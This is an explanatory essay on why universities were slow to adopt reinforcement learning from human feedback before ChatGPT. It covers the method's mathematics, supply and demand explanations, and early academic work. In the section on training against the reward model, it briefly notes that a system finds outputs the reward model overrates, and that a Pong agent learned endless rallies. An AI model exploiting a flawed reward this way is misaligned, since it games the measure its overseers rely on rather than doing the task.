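# Why few university groups took up reinforcement learning from human feedback between 2017 and 2022

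## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is, and how its neglect could be explained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula, such as a faithful summary or a backflip by a simulated robot. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022. By then the method was more than five years old. Its main papers had come from three companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. University groups seem to have taken it up in large numbers only after ChatGPT's launch.

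If that is right, it is odd, because the idea did not start in those companies. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, published TAMER, a system in which an agent learns from a person's scores of its actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) cited ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and described their algorithm as following the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and co-authors. Christiano's team scaled the approach up to large neural networks and much harder tasks. Academics therefore had the idea but left most of its development to others for some years. Either they lacked something they needed to pursue it, or they had the means but saw little reason to do so.

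### From comparisons to a trained model

For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a language model that could condense a post from the discussion site Reddit into a couple of sentences. They started with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned it on summaries written by people. This produced a competent but unremarkable summarizer. They then used human feedback to train it further, in three steps.

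The model writes several summaries of one post. A labeler reads the post and two of the summaries, then picks the better summary. This judgement is called a preference comparison. Labelers compare outputs rather than giving each one a mark out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on artificial tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful as scores.

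**A reward model learns to predict the choices.** Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the system tries, and people cannot supply that many. Ziegler and colleagues ran their training on two million outputs; for their simpler tasks they had 5,000 human judgements. A second network, the reward model, fills the gap. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives a single number, r(x, y), for an output y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

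P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made come out as probable. When the labeler preferred A, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

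loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31, using natural logarithms. Had the model scored them the other way round, the predicted chance would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give 0.69. Each update therefore pushes A's score up and B's down, and it pushes harder the more wrong the model was.

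The formula simplifies by treating all labelers as one judge with a single scale of quality and some random error. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it slightly by assuming that a person chooses at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

**The system trains against the reward model.** The language model now writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Most early RLHF on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far any one update can move the model. Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a system under pressure to score well will find outputs that the approximation overrates. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained on a corrected reward:

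R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the correction. If β is 0.1 and training has made the model 20 times as likely to write a certain summary, the logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the summary loses 0.3 points and a score of 1.5 becomes 1.2. The average of the log ratio over the model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the correction is called the KL penalty.

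The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep text coherent and on topic in tasks where labelers judged only its style.

Researchers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and repeat the process. Later writers often number the steps of this same procedure differently, counting the initial fine-tuning on human examples as step one and the comparisons and reward model together as step two.

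### The five releases

Five releases from the companies serve as test cases here:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to the language model GPT-2 and released code and human ratings.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and released their comparisons.
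- March 2022: Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, presented InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following general instructions.
- 2022: Anthropic released an open dataset of human preferences about an assistant's replies.

### What a group needs

The reward model's loss takes three lines of code in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so the mathematics is not the obstacle. A project needs several other things, and a university group might be short of any of them.

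The obvious possible explanation is computing power, often measured in GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 24 hours). RLHF needs more of it than ordinary fine-tuning because the last step uses four networks at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value network, which PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect. In the summarization work, the reward model and the value network were as large as the language model. The load depends on the size of the networks, ranging from trivial for a small one that plays Atari to serious for a model with billions of parameters.

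The group also needs a capable base model whose parameters it can change. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of good outputs that the model already produces occasionally. If the model never produces any, labelers can only choose between bad ones. Lambert therefore holds that RLHF works well only from a strong starting point. A group can study a model through a paid service that returns text, but the last step of RLHF changes the model's parameters. For that step, a group outside the company that runs the service normally needs open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, run and fine-tune.

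Human ratings cost money, and paying for them does not guarantee that they measure the right thing. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing would give 25%. To address this problem, Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement on choices between two summaries. Guessing gives 50% on that task, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Such supervision takes staff time as well as wages. For the period after ChatGPT, Lambert puts serious data budgets at $100,000 to $1 million, more than groups that work in the open can afford.

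Simulated feedback, however, is a cheap substitute for human feedback, with a program supplying the preference labels. Christiano and colleagues used it alongside their human experiments. Where a game had a known score, the program preferred whichever clip had earned more points. A group can make a lot of progress on the algorithm with such labels, but can't use them to learn what people prefer.

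That leaves working code and know-how. According to Lambert, most of the programming difficulty lies in handling the data and spreading the training across many machines. Know-how is harder to define, but it includes the small decisions that make a run succeed, such as giving the value network its own parameters so that its early updates do not damage the language model. Only some of this was published. As late as 2023, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that very few descriptions of how to train reward models existed, and that companies had historically not released the models themselves.

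### Supply, demand and academic reward

A supply-side explanation for the slow uptake is that academics would have done the work but lacked one of these inputs. A demand-side explanation is that they could have had the inputs, but too few people wanted the results. "Uptake" here means university-led research that uses or extends a released method, model or dataset, which excludes papers that only cite InstructGPT in their introductions.

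The word "demand" tends to obscure who wants the research. Outside demand comes from companies, customers, employers and funders. Academic reward is what a researcher gains inside academia: acceptance by reviewers, citations, posts and grants. A funder's interest counts as outside demand until there is a grant to win, which is an academic reward. Otherwise, outside demand and academic reward can differ widely. OpenAI had paying customers, and Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT largely on prompts that users had typed into the company's own test interface. They also found that RLHF made the model worse on several public benchmarks unless they took steps to prevent it. Such losses make a paper less attractive for a doctoral student whose reviewers look at those benchmarks, even if a company whose customers prefer the new model would find the decision easy.

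Economists have debated for decades the similar question of whether advances in science and engineering drive innovation (the technology-push view) or the needs of markets and users do (the demand-pull view). By the 1970s, a series of empirical studies seemed to have settled the debate in favor of demand pull. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes one of these studies, in which recognition of a technical opportunity was the primary factor in only 21% of successful innovations, compared with 45% for market factors and 30% for manufacturing needs.

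Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Their main complaint was that the studies defined demand so broadly that almost anything counted. Human wants are endless, so one can find a want behind any invention after the fact. According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter standard, which required a demonstrable shift in the demand curve, meaning that buyers want more at a given price than before. They considered both supply and demand crucial, and objected to exclusive attention to one of them.

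The complaint applies fairly strongly to RLHF. People in 2019 wanted well-behaved chatbots, but only in the general sense that people always want useful things. A demand-side explanation needs firmer evidence, such as job offers, paying customers, or a change in what reviewers accept. The older studies also looked mostly at innovations that had succeeded, and the five releases were likewise chosen because the method later became famous. They can therefore show what academics did with each release, but not how academics treat company research in general.

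Demand does not reliably produce the technology either. Nemet found in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (2009) that filings of highly cited wind-power patents fell steeply just as government policy created a multi-billion-dollar market. An invention can also meet no demand. Thomas Edison's first invention was a machine that tallied votes in Congress almost instantly, and Kline and Rosenberg write in *An Overview of Innovation* that several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted.

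### A supply change that economists could measure

Supply and demand usually move together, which makes them hard to separate. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes a case in which supply moved more or less alone. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. It required licences, annual reports on experiments and a share of revenue from any later product. The US National Institutes of Health then negotiated agreements that gave academics access on simple, royalty-free terms, to Cre-lox in 1998 and to Onco in 1999. A third kind of engineered mouse, the knock-out mouse, had been freely available all along because the University of Utah never enforced its patent.

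That gave the economists a comparison group, since any general rise in interest in engineered mice would affect knock-out mice too. They took 2,171 papers that each introduced one new mouse, and counted each paper's annual citations as a measure of how much other scientists used the mouse. After allowing two years for new work to reach print, they found that the agreements had raised annual citations by about 30% relative to the comparison group. The effect was larger for Cre-lox (47%), which no open repository had stocked, than for Onco (27%), which scientists could already get informally. Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. In the journal version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) again report entry by new researchers and a wider spread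 of research topics.

This is good evidence that a missing input can hold academics back, and that they respond when it arrives. But mouse geneticists already wanted the mice. They had lobbied for years, and some shared animals against the advice of their own universities. The study therefore measures the effect of supply when demand is high, and leaves open its effect when there is little demand. If academics were similarly eager to work on RLHF but unable to, we should find complaints about access, attempts to build substitutes, and work on smaller models or with simulated feedback.

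Murray and colleagues also give a reason to consider academic reward separately from outside demand. In their theoretical model, a firm can direct its scientists to the most practical line of work and pays them a higher wage for the lost freedom, while a university lets researchers choose. Even strong outside demand can therefore change little at universities unless it changes what researchers themselves stand to gain.

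### What a single case can show

RLHF has no comparison group as clean as the knock-out mice, but each of the five releases made some inputs available and not others. If an input was available and uptake did not follow, that input alone was not enough, though it may still have been necessary if another input was missing. If uptake came without the input, the input was not necessary, at least for the sort of research that people did. For example, an academic paper on RLHF with simulated feedback shows only that one can study the algorithm without human ratings.

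A toy rule makes the point about "not enough" concrete. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a group starts a project when

p × R > C

where p is the chance of success, R the reward if it succeeds, and C the cost, including whatever else the group could have done with its time. Let p = 0.2, R = 100 and C = 50. The expected reward is 20, well short of the cost.

| Change | p × R | C | Does the project start? |
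|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | No |
| Double p | 40 | 50 | No |
| Double R | 40 | 50 | No |
| Halve C | 20 | 25 | No |
| Double p and double R | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| Double p and halve C | 40 | 25 | Yes |
| Double R and halve C | 40 | 25 | Yes |

Good public code and an open base model both raise p and lower C. Academic reward works through R, as does outside demand where it reaches the researcher. If this group received the code and still did nothing, that would not show that code was never the problem. Similarly, if the reward doubled with no code available and nothing happened, that would not rule out demand as a factor. When both change in the same year and the project starts, it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause, though one can still ask whether either would have been enough alone.

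The size of a change also matters. Doubling the reward in the table is not enough, but raising it from 100 to 260 would be, with nothing else changed, because 0.2 × 260 is 52, which exceeds the cost of 50. So even if a modest rise in interest produced no uptake, a very large one might have. A group that already owned the machines and had a student who knew PPO might have faced a cost of 15 instead of 50, and would have started at once. We should therefore expect a few early university papers even if most groups were far below the threshold, and finding some does not show that every group could get the inputs.

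## How much university research on human feedback there was

Whether universities neglected human feedback depends on what counts as research on it. Before 2023, hardly any university group trained a language model as in the summarization example. But several had used human ratings to improve translation and summarization systems, and some of that work came out before OpenAI's first publication on human feedback and language. If robots and games are included, universities produced a large literature that started well before 2017.

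It helps to define the neglected work in three ways:

- **Narrow:** tuning a language model against a reward model learned from people's comparisons of outputs. This is RLHF as the companies practised it on text from 2019.
- **Middle:** any reinforcement learning from human ratings of language. This adds translation systems, scores in place of comparisons, and indirect signals such as clicks or the mood of a reply. Experiments with simulated ratings belong here too if their purpose is to learn from people eventually.
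- **Broad:** preference-based reinforcement learning in any setting, including robots and games.

There does not seem to be a good yearly count under any of these definitions that separates universities from companies, so an answer has to come from surveys and counts of neighbouring fields. Citations of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues would be a poor substitute, since a citing paper may come from a robotics group or another company, or may mention the work in only one sentence of its introduction.

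### The name came later than the work

A keyword search for "RLHF" misses most of the early research. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and Christiano's team still used that term for its method in 2017. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the newer name to a 2021 Anthropic paper and OpenAI's 2022 publications.

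The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" was already in use in 2017, when Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé and Jordan Boyd-Graber, at the University of Maryland, opened the abstract of a paper by calling machine translation a natural candidate for it. Translation researchers mostly used the term "bandit feedback", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The system receives a rating only for the translation it produced, not for any alternative. A search for "preferences" or "alignment" would not find these papers.

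The meaning of "RLHF" has also widened. Kaufmann and colleagues now use it for learning from corrections, advice, numerical scores and comments in plain language, as well as from comparisons. A count of RLHF research from 2018 will therefore be much higher under today's meaning than if it includes only the kind of work people called RLHF in 2022.

### The narrow definition: almost all companies

The most useful survey for language is Kirk, Bean and colleagues' *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023). They searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and the language section of the preprint server arXiv, up to 17 February 2023, for titles with at least two words from a list that included "human", "feedback" and "preferences". They then followed the references and ended up with 95 papers, of which 72 trained or adapted a system to produce text that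 people prefer or value. Twenty-two of the 72 dated from 2014 to 2019 and used older kinds of model. The other 50 used large language models, a category the survey defined broadly enough to include fairly small models from 2018.

Kirk and colleagues coded every paper's authors as academic, industrial or mixed, but published no totals. Their description of the standard method still gives a rough answer. They name ten papers when they explain which model each project started from, and companies led all ten. OpenAI led four, DeepMind three, Anthropic two and the Chinese company Baidu one. A few of these fit the narrow definition only loosely, because the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several outputs rather than for reinforcement learning. Even if the definition is stretched slightly to include them, there are no university-led papers. Kirk and colleagues thought it almost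 certain that they had missed some papers, so the true number may not be zero, but a large university literature would have been hard to miss.

Universities appear much more often in the survey's next category, where the reward comes from something other than people's judgements of the model's own outputs. At the Technical University of Darmstadt, Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych (2018) simulated a person choosing between two summaries with a program that picked the one with the higher ROUGE score, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. They tried one version that never erred and two that made mistakes. Groups at Dartmouth College and the University of California, Los Angeles took rewards from classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels to recognise moral or value-laden text. These groups were plainly interested in steering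 language models with reinforcement learning, but they did not ask people to compare the models' outputs.

### The middle definition: small, and growing before ChatGPT

Sorting the 50 papers on large language models by the dates in the survey's reference list gives the nearest thing to a yearly series for the middle definition. The 50 include papers from companies as well as universities, and some used ordinary fine-tuning or prompts instead of reinforcement learning.

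*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a rough comparison for the years after the survey's cutoff. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, and pick out those on AI safety.

| Year | Papers on large language models in the survey by Kirk and colleagues | AI safety papers at the three conferences | Safety's share of accepted papers |
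|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | not counted | not counted |
| 2019 | 5 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 6 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 12 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 23 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 3 (to 17 February) | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | not counted | 370 | 4.2% |

Both series start low. The survey's numbers roughly doubled in 2021 and again in 2022, and all but four of the 2022 papers appeared before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November. Interest was therefore already rising before the launch, at least among companies and universities combined. The conference numbers rose much more steeply afterwards.

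The conference data also suggest that the three conferences accepted at most about 60 papers on training models to follow human wishes from 2019 to 2022, counting all institutions. They accepted about 16,000 papers in total, and the classifier labelled 114 of them as AI safety. This work was one of 17 safety subfields, and from 2020 to 2022 it was smaller than research on attacks that fool a model with altered inputs. The true number could be higher, because the classifier could have labelled papers on learning from preferences as general capabilities, and translation researchers tend to publish at language conferences, which the analysis did not cover.

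### The broad definition: no neglect

For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a map that groups scientific papers by their citations of one another. They looked for clusters on "reward learning", research in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of being given a formula for it. They found three, with 2,252, 1,352 and 435 papers, and read samples to estimate how much of each was relevant. Their two published sets of estimates, which differ for two of the clusters, imply that roughly 2,500 to 2,900 of the 4,039 papers were about reward learning.

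Most of this was robotics, and in the largest cluster the robots learned mainly by watching demonstrations rather than from preferences, so the number of papers that fit even the broad definition is a good deal smaller. Toner and Acharya broke the papers down by country, not by type of institution. But the three most-cited works in the clusters, from 2000, 2004 and 2009, all came from university researchers, and publication was already steady in the early 2010s. Academics had therefore been working on how machines could learn goals from people for a long time. Toner and Acharya's impression was that much of this work had practical aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users.

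The premise that few university groups took up reinforcement learning from human feedback is therefore false under the broad definition and strongly supported under the narrow one. The middle definition is worth a closer look because it covers few enough early university papers to examine one by one. But small counts are hard to interpret without a comparison, so that comes first.

### Small compared with what?

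The count of ten company-led RLHF papers and no university-led ones is striking because universities published most AI research. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified papers in arXiv's AI section by their authors' employers. Of the 14,805 papers in 2022, 6,358 were by academics alone, nearly eight times the 822 by company researchers alone, and 3,186 were by both together. The method could not determine the authors' employers for the other 4,438, but when Maganur and Kejriwal checked a sample of these by hand, about 70% were purely academic.

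Jointly written papers make any such comparison slippery, and researchers count them in at least three ways:

- Maganur and Kejriwal call a paper mixed if it has at least one academic and one company affiliation. With the undetermined papers left out, that describes 31% of the 2022 total. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, applied a similar rule to two older conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and found 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 from 2010 to 2023, or 9%.
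- Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper and half the citations.
- The LessWrong analysis credits a company as the main organisation only if its own staff led the work.

The last rule comes closest to measuring uptake. It matters for the early language papers because two of the best-known ones had co-authors at eBay and Google.

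Citations can also make academic work look scarcer than it was to someone who learns the field from its famous papers. Strauss and colleagues compared six leading American universities with five AI companies from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities had 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, and the companies had 383. But the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper across their generative AI research as a whole, compared with about 22 for the universities, after credit for joint work was split.

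The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project that tracks scientific publishing, found that the number of AI safety articles grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022 (*The state of global AI safety research*), while AI research as a whole somewhat more than doubled (*The state of global AI research*). Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers of safety articles. This makes it hard to argue that academics avoided safety as such. But ETO counted only about 30,000 safety articles over those years, around 2% of AI research, and its definition of safety includes algorithmic fairness, explainable models, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from). RLHF would be a very small part of that total. The growth therefore shows that academics could move into new safety topics quickly, but it explains almost nothing about why they did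 not take up RLHF.

Some delay in university research is also normal. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that universities trailed companies by about two years on fashionable topics at ICML and NeurIPS, including reinforcement learning. On that schedule, university follow-ups to the 2017 paper would be expected around 2019, and follow-ups to the first language model work around 2021. There was too little time to expect many follow-ups to InstructGPT before ChatGPT arrived roughly nine months later.

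### Translation: ratings from simulations, volunteers and shoppers

The earliest university work on human feedback for language concentrated on machine translation. Translation systems normally learn from human translations, which are expensive. Ratings are cheaper, and people who can't translate well may still recognise a bad translation.

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber tested whether a system could learn from ratings alone, in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). They trained a translation model conventionally, then improved it with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network produces the translation and a second predicts the reward. A program, rather than people, rated each translation by its similarity to an existing human one. The researchers then altered the ratings to imitate those of real people by making them coarser,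 as on a five-point scale, adding random variation, and skewing them to be too harsh or too generous. The system still improved by the standard automatic measures. This was good evidence that the algorithm could cope with flawed ratings, provided that the flaws in real people's ratings resemble the simulated ones.

In 2018, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler published *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, a study led from Heidelberg University. They collected real human judgements of translations in two forms, scores on a five-point scale and choices between pairs, then trained a reward model on the judgements and tuned the translation system against it. With scores for only 800 translations, the system gained more than one point of BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches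 a human one. The gain was modest, but researchers in the field would take it seriously.

This is very close to RLHF, and it came a year before OpenAI's first paper applying the method to text. The main differences are that the system could only translate, and that scores worked better than comparisons. Raters agreed about equally well on scores and comparisons, but scores were more reliable once the researchers had adjusted for each rater's strictness. The reward model also learned more easily from scores. Ziegler and colleagues later reported the opposite, finding that people struggled to score texts consistently. Translation may be easier to score than style because a rater can check a translation against the original.

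Another paper from 2018, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tested feedback from real users. Kreutzer and Riezler wrote it with Shahram Khadivi and Evgeny Matusov of eBay, which translated the titles of items for sale and let shoppers rate the translations from one to five stars. The ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. An indirect signal from shoppers who searched in one language for items listed in another was more useful. Their behaviour indicated which words a good translation should contain, and training on it improved both search and translation quality.

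The academics got real users by working with a company that had them, and the ratings that looked most like human feedback were the least useful part of the data. This makes it easier to understand why OpenAI later trained and supervised its labelers. A group with a free supply of public ratings could therefore still have lacked human feedback good enough to learn from.

### Summarization and dialogue

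By 2019 some language researchers were complaining that summarization systems trained to maximise ROUGE scored well on it but often produced summaries people disliked. Florian Böhm, Yang Gao and colleagues, mostly at Darmstadt, responded in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) by training a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries from an existing dataset, then using it to train a summarizer. The learned reward matched human judgement much better than ROUGE did. In a test, human readers also rated the resulting summaries higher than those from ROUGE-trained systems and from the best systems trained only on examples. The group released its code and reward model.

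Böhm's paper, which used no new human labels, appeared in September 2019, the same month as the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. It comes closest of all the university studies to the narrow definition. OpenAI's summarization work, published a year later, also used human judgement to address the shortcomings of ROUGE.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), by Natasha Jaques, Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, was an MIT project, with a co-author at Google, on open-ended conversation. People chatted with a set of bots, and instead of asking for ratings, the researchers inferred what people liked from the conversations themselves, for instance from the sentiment of their replies. The bots then learned from the stored conversations without trying out new behaviour on anyone. Algorithms that learn this way tend to overestimate options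 they have seldom seen, so the researchers penalised the bots for moving away from a model already trained on ordinary dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues applied the same kind of KL penalty to GPT-2 a few months later. In conversations with people, the retrained bots did significantly better than bots trained with earlier methods for learning from stored data.

These studies were unusual even among academic papers on human preferences. In the 22 older papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, few researchers collected direct human feedback. Most inferred it from existing signals, wrote rules for what a good reply looks like, or simulated it from a dataset. They wanted better translations, more personal chatbots and easier online shopping, and none set out to align a system with human values. They generally judged success by the measures their field already used. Kirk and colleagues hesitated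 to include some of the translation papers in their survey because the researchers had treated translation mainly as an objective task, scored with BLEU.

Academic incentives could explain this. In translation and summarization, a new method had to beat the existing ones on BLEU or ROUGE. Human feedback is most valuable where such measures are misleading, so a method could do well with human readers and still get mediocre scores. Böhm's group got around this by making the failure of ROUGE the subject of its paper. We can't tell from the published papers how often reviewers rejected such work.

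### Why many language researchers distrusted reinforcement learning

University groups also had a reasonable technical reason to avoid reinforcement learning from human feedback. Language researchers had tried reinforcement learning for years, usually with BLEU or ROUGE scores as the reward, and many thought it was unstable and brought little improvement.

In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain why reinforcement learning is hard to apply to text. The model acts by choosing the next token (a word or a piece of one), typically from about 32,000 options, whereas an Atari game offers at most 18 actions. There are therefore about 10^90 possible texts of only 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The possible inputs are just as varied, so the model constantly receives inputs that were not in its training data. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore consider it necessary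 to train the model on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins.

The standard algorithms make this dependence on the starting model severe. They estimate how to change the model from outputs that the model itself produces:

gradient of expected reward = average over sampled outputs y of [ R(x, y) × gradient of log π(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is again the probability of output y, and R is its reward. Outputs that are never sampled contribute nothing. If an excellent translation of a sentence has a probability of one in a million, and training draws 100,000 translations of that sentence, the chance of drawing the excellent one at least once is about 10%, so even with a perfect reward the model would usually learn nothing about it.

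In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Leshem Choshen, Lior Fox and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proved that one of the most common methods in the field did not maximise the expected reward, and showed that others would take impractically long to reach a good solution. They thought reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the starting model was already close to the right translation. They also suspected that some published gains had nothing to do with the reward. Training tends to raise the probability of words the model already ranks as most likely, and this alone can improve the score.

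If that was right, the improvement reported in a paper on human feedback for translation might have occurred without the feedback. A doctoral student choosing a topic in 2020 had good reason to hesitate over this one. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer (2021) repeated the experiments under a wider range of conditions. They found that the reward did matter when the algorithm explored enough alternatives and the researchers scaled the rewards sensibly. The method had been fragile partly because of how people had set it up.

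In October 2022, Rajkumar Ramamurthy, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues from universities and non-profit institutes, including the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published a broader reply, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* They used pretrained language models instead of systems built for one task. They also released a software library for tuning such models with any reward, and a benchmark of text-generation tasks for comparing algorithms. Reinforcement learning generally matched preferences better than ordinary fine-tuning. Their new algorithm, which narrows the choice of words at each step, was more stable than PPO.

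The rewards in that benchmark were automated stand-ins for human preference, so it tested the algorithms more than the feedback. But the paper is good evidence about what held academics back. It cites the lack of open-source libraries and benchmarks as an obstacle, as a supply-side explanation would predict. Less than two months before ChatGPT's launch, the researchers also thought they still had to persuade colleagues that reinforcement learning was practical for language.

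The argument between critics and defenders also makes it hard to separate supply from demand. Academics who believed that reinforcement learning did not work on text had little wish to pursue it, but that lack of demand may have partly reflected a lack of strong models. Choshen's main objection applied to weak starting models, so better base models would have weakened it even if nobody had changed their mind about the value of human feedback.

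### What the university groups managed without

The studies on translation, summarization and dialogue rule out several simple explanations for the lack of university work under the middle definition.

This work did not require large-scale computing. Most of the older systems that Kirk and colleagues reviewed were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and predate today's language models, and university groups routinely trained them. Groups also did not need a company's general-purpose base model, because they could train their own translation systems on public collections such as translated TED talks or the proceedings of the European Parliament.

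Human ratings were a smaller obstacle than later budgets suggest. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) says that hiring labelers costs too much for most researchers, and that open datasets cannot keep up with what people think of a changing model's outputs. This fairly describes training a general assistant, which needs judgements on every kind of request. For a single task, though, Kreutzer's group needed scores for 800 translations, and Böhm's group reused 2,500 rated summaries. Even the larger projects involved few people. Kirk and colleagues found that in most of the papers on large language models, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the system. Money limited how many judgements a university could buy and how closely it could supervise the raters, but did not prevent a first experiment.

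A few universities also had the expertise. Groups at Heidelberg and Darmstadt each published several of the early papers, and Kreutzer wrote or co-wrote most of the translation work described here. These groups already had experience with reinforcement learning on text. A group starting from scratch in 2018 had to write much of its own code for a method that many colleagues distrusted.

A good starting model is the input most likely to have been necessary. Each of these projects began with a system that could already do its task tolerably well, and Choshen's analysis explains why reinforcement learning could do little without one. Academics could build such a system for translation, but not one that followed arbitrary instructions, which is the kind of model that later made human feedback well known. The early university work therefore shows that academics could study learning from human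 ratings with what they had in 2018, but not whether they could have produced anything like InstructGPT.

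## The 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots

In the first of the five releases, Christiano and colleagues trained their agents from scratch and used no language model. Lack of a good starting model, the shortage most likely to have held back language researchers, therefore cannot explain any neglect of this work. A university group could still have lacked computing power, human comparisons, working code, know-how or interest.

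### What the experiments did

The team worked on seven Atari games and eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to run, hop or reach for a target. Each task already had a reward, such as the game's score, but the researchers hid it from the agent. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the sum was the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

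While the agent practiced, people compared clips of its latest attempts and the reward model learned from their choices. The researchers trained three copies of the reward model and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed most. People had to stay involved throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

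The experiments required little human labour. Training an agent took 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison, so a task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

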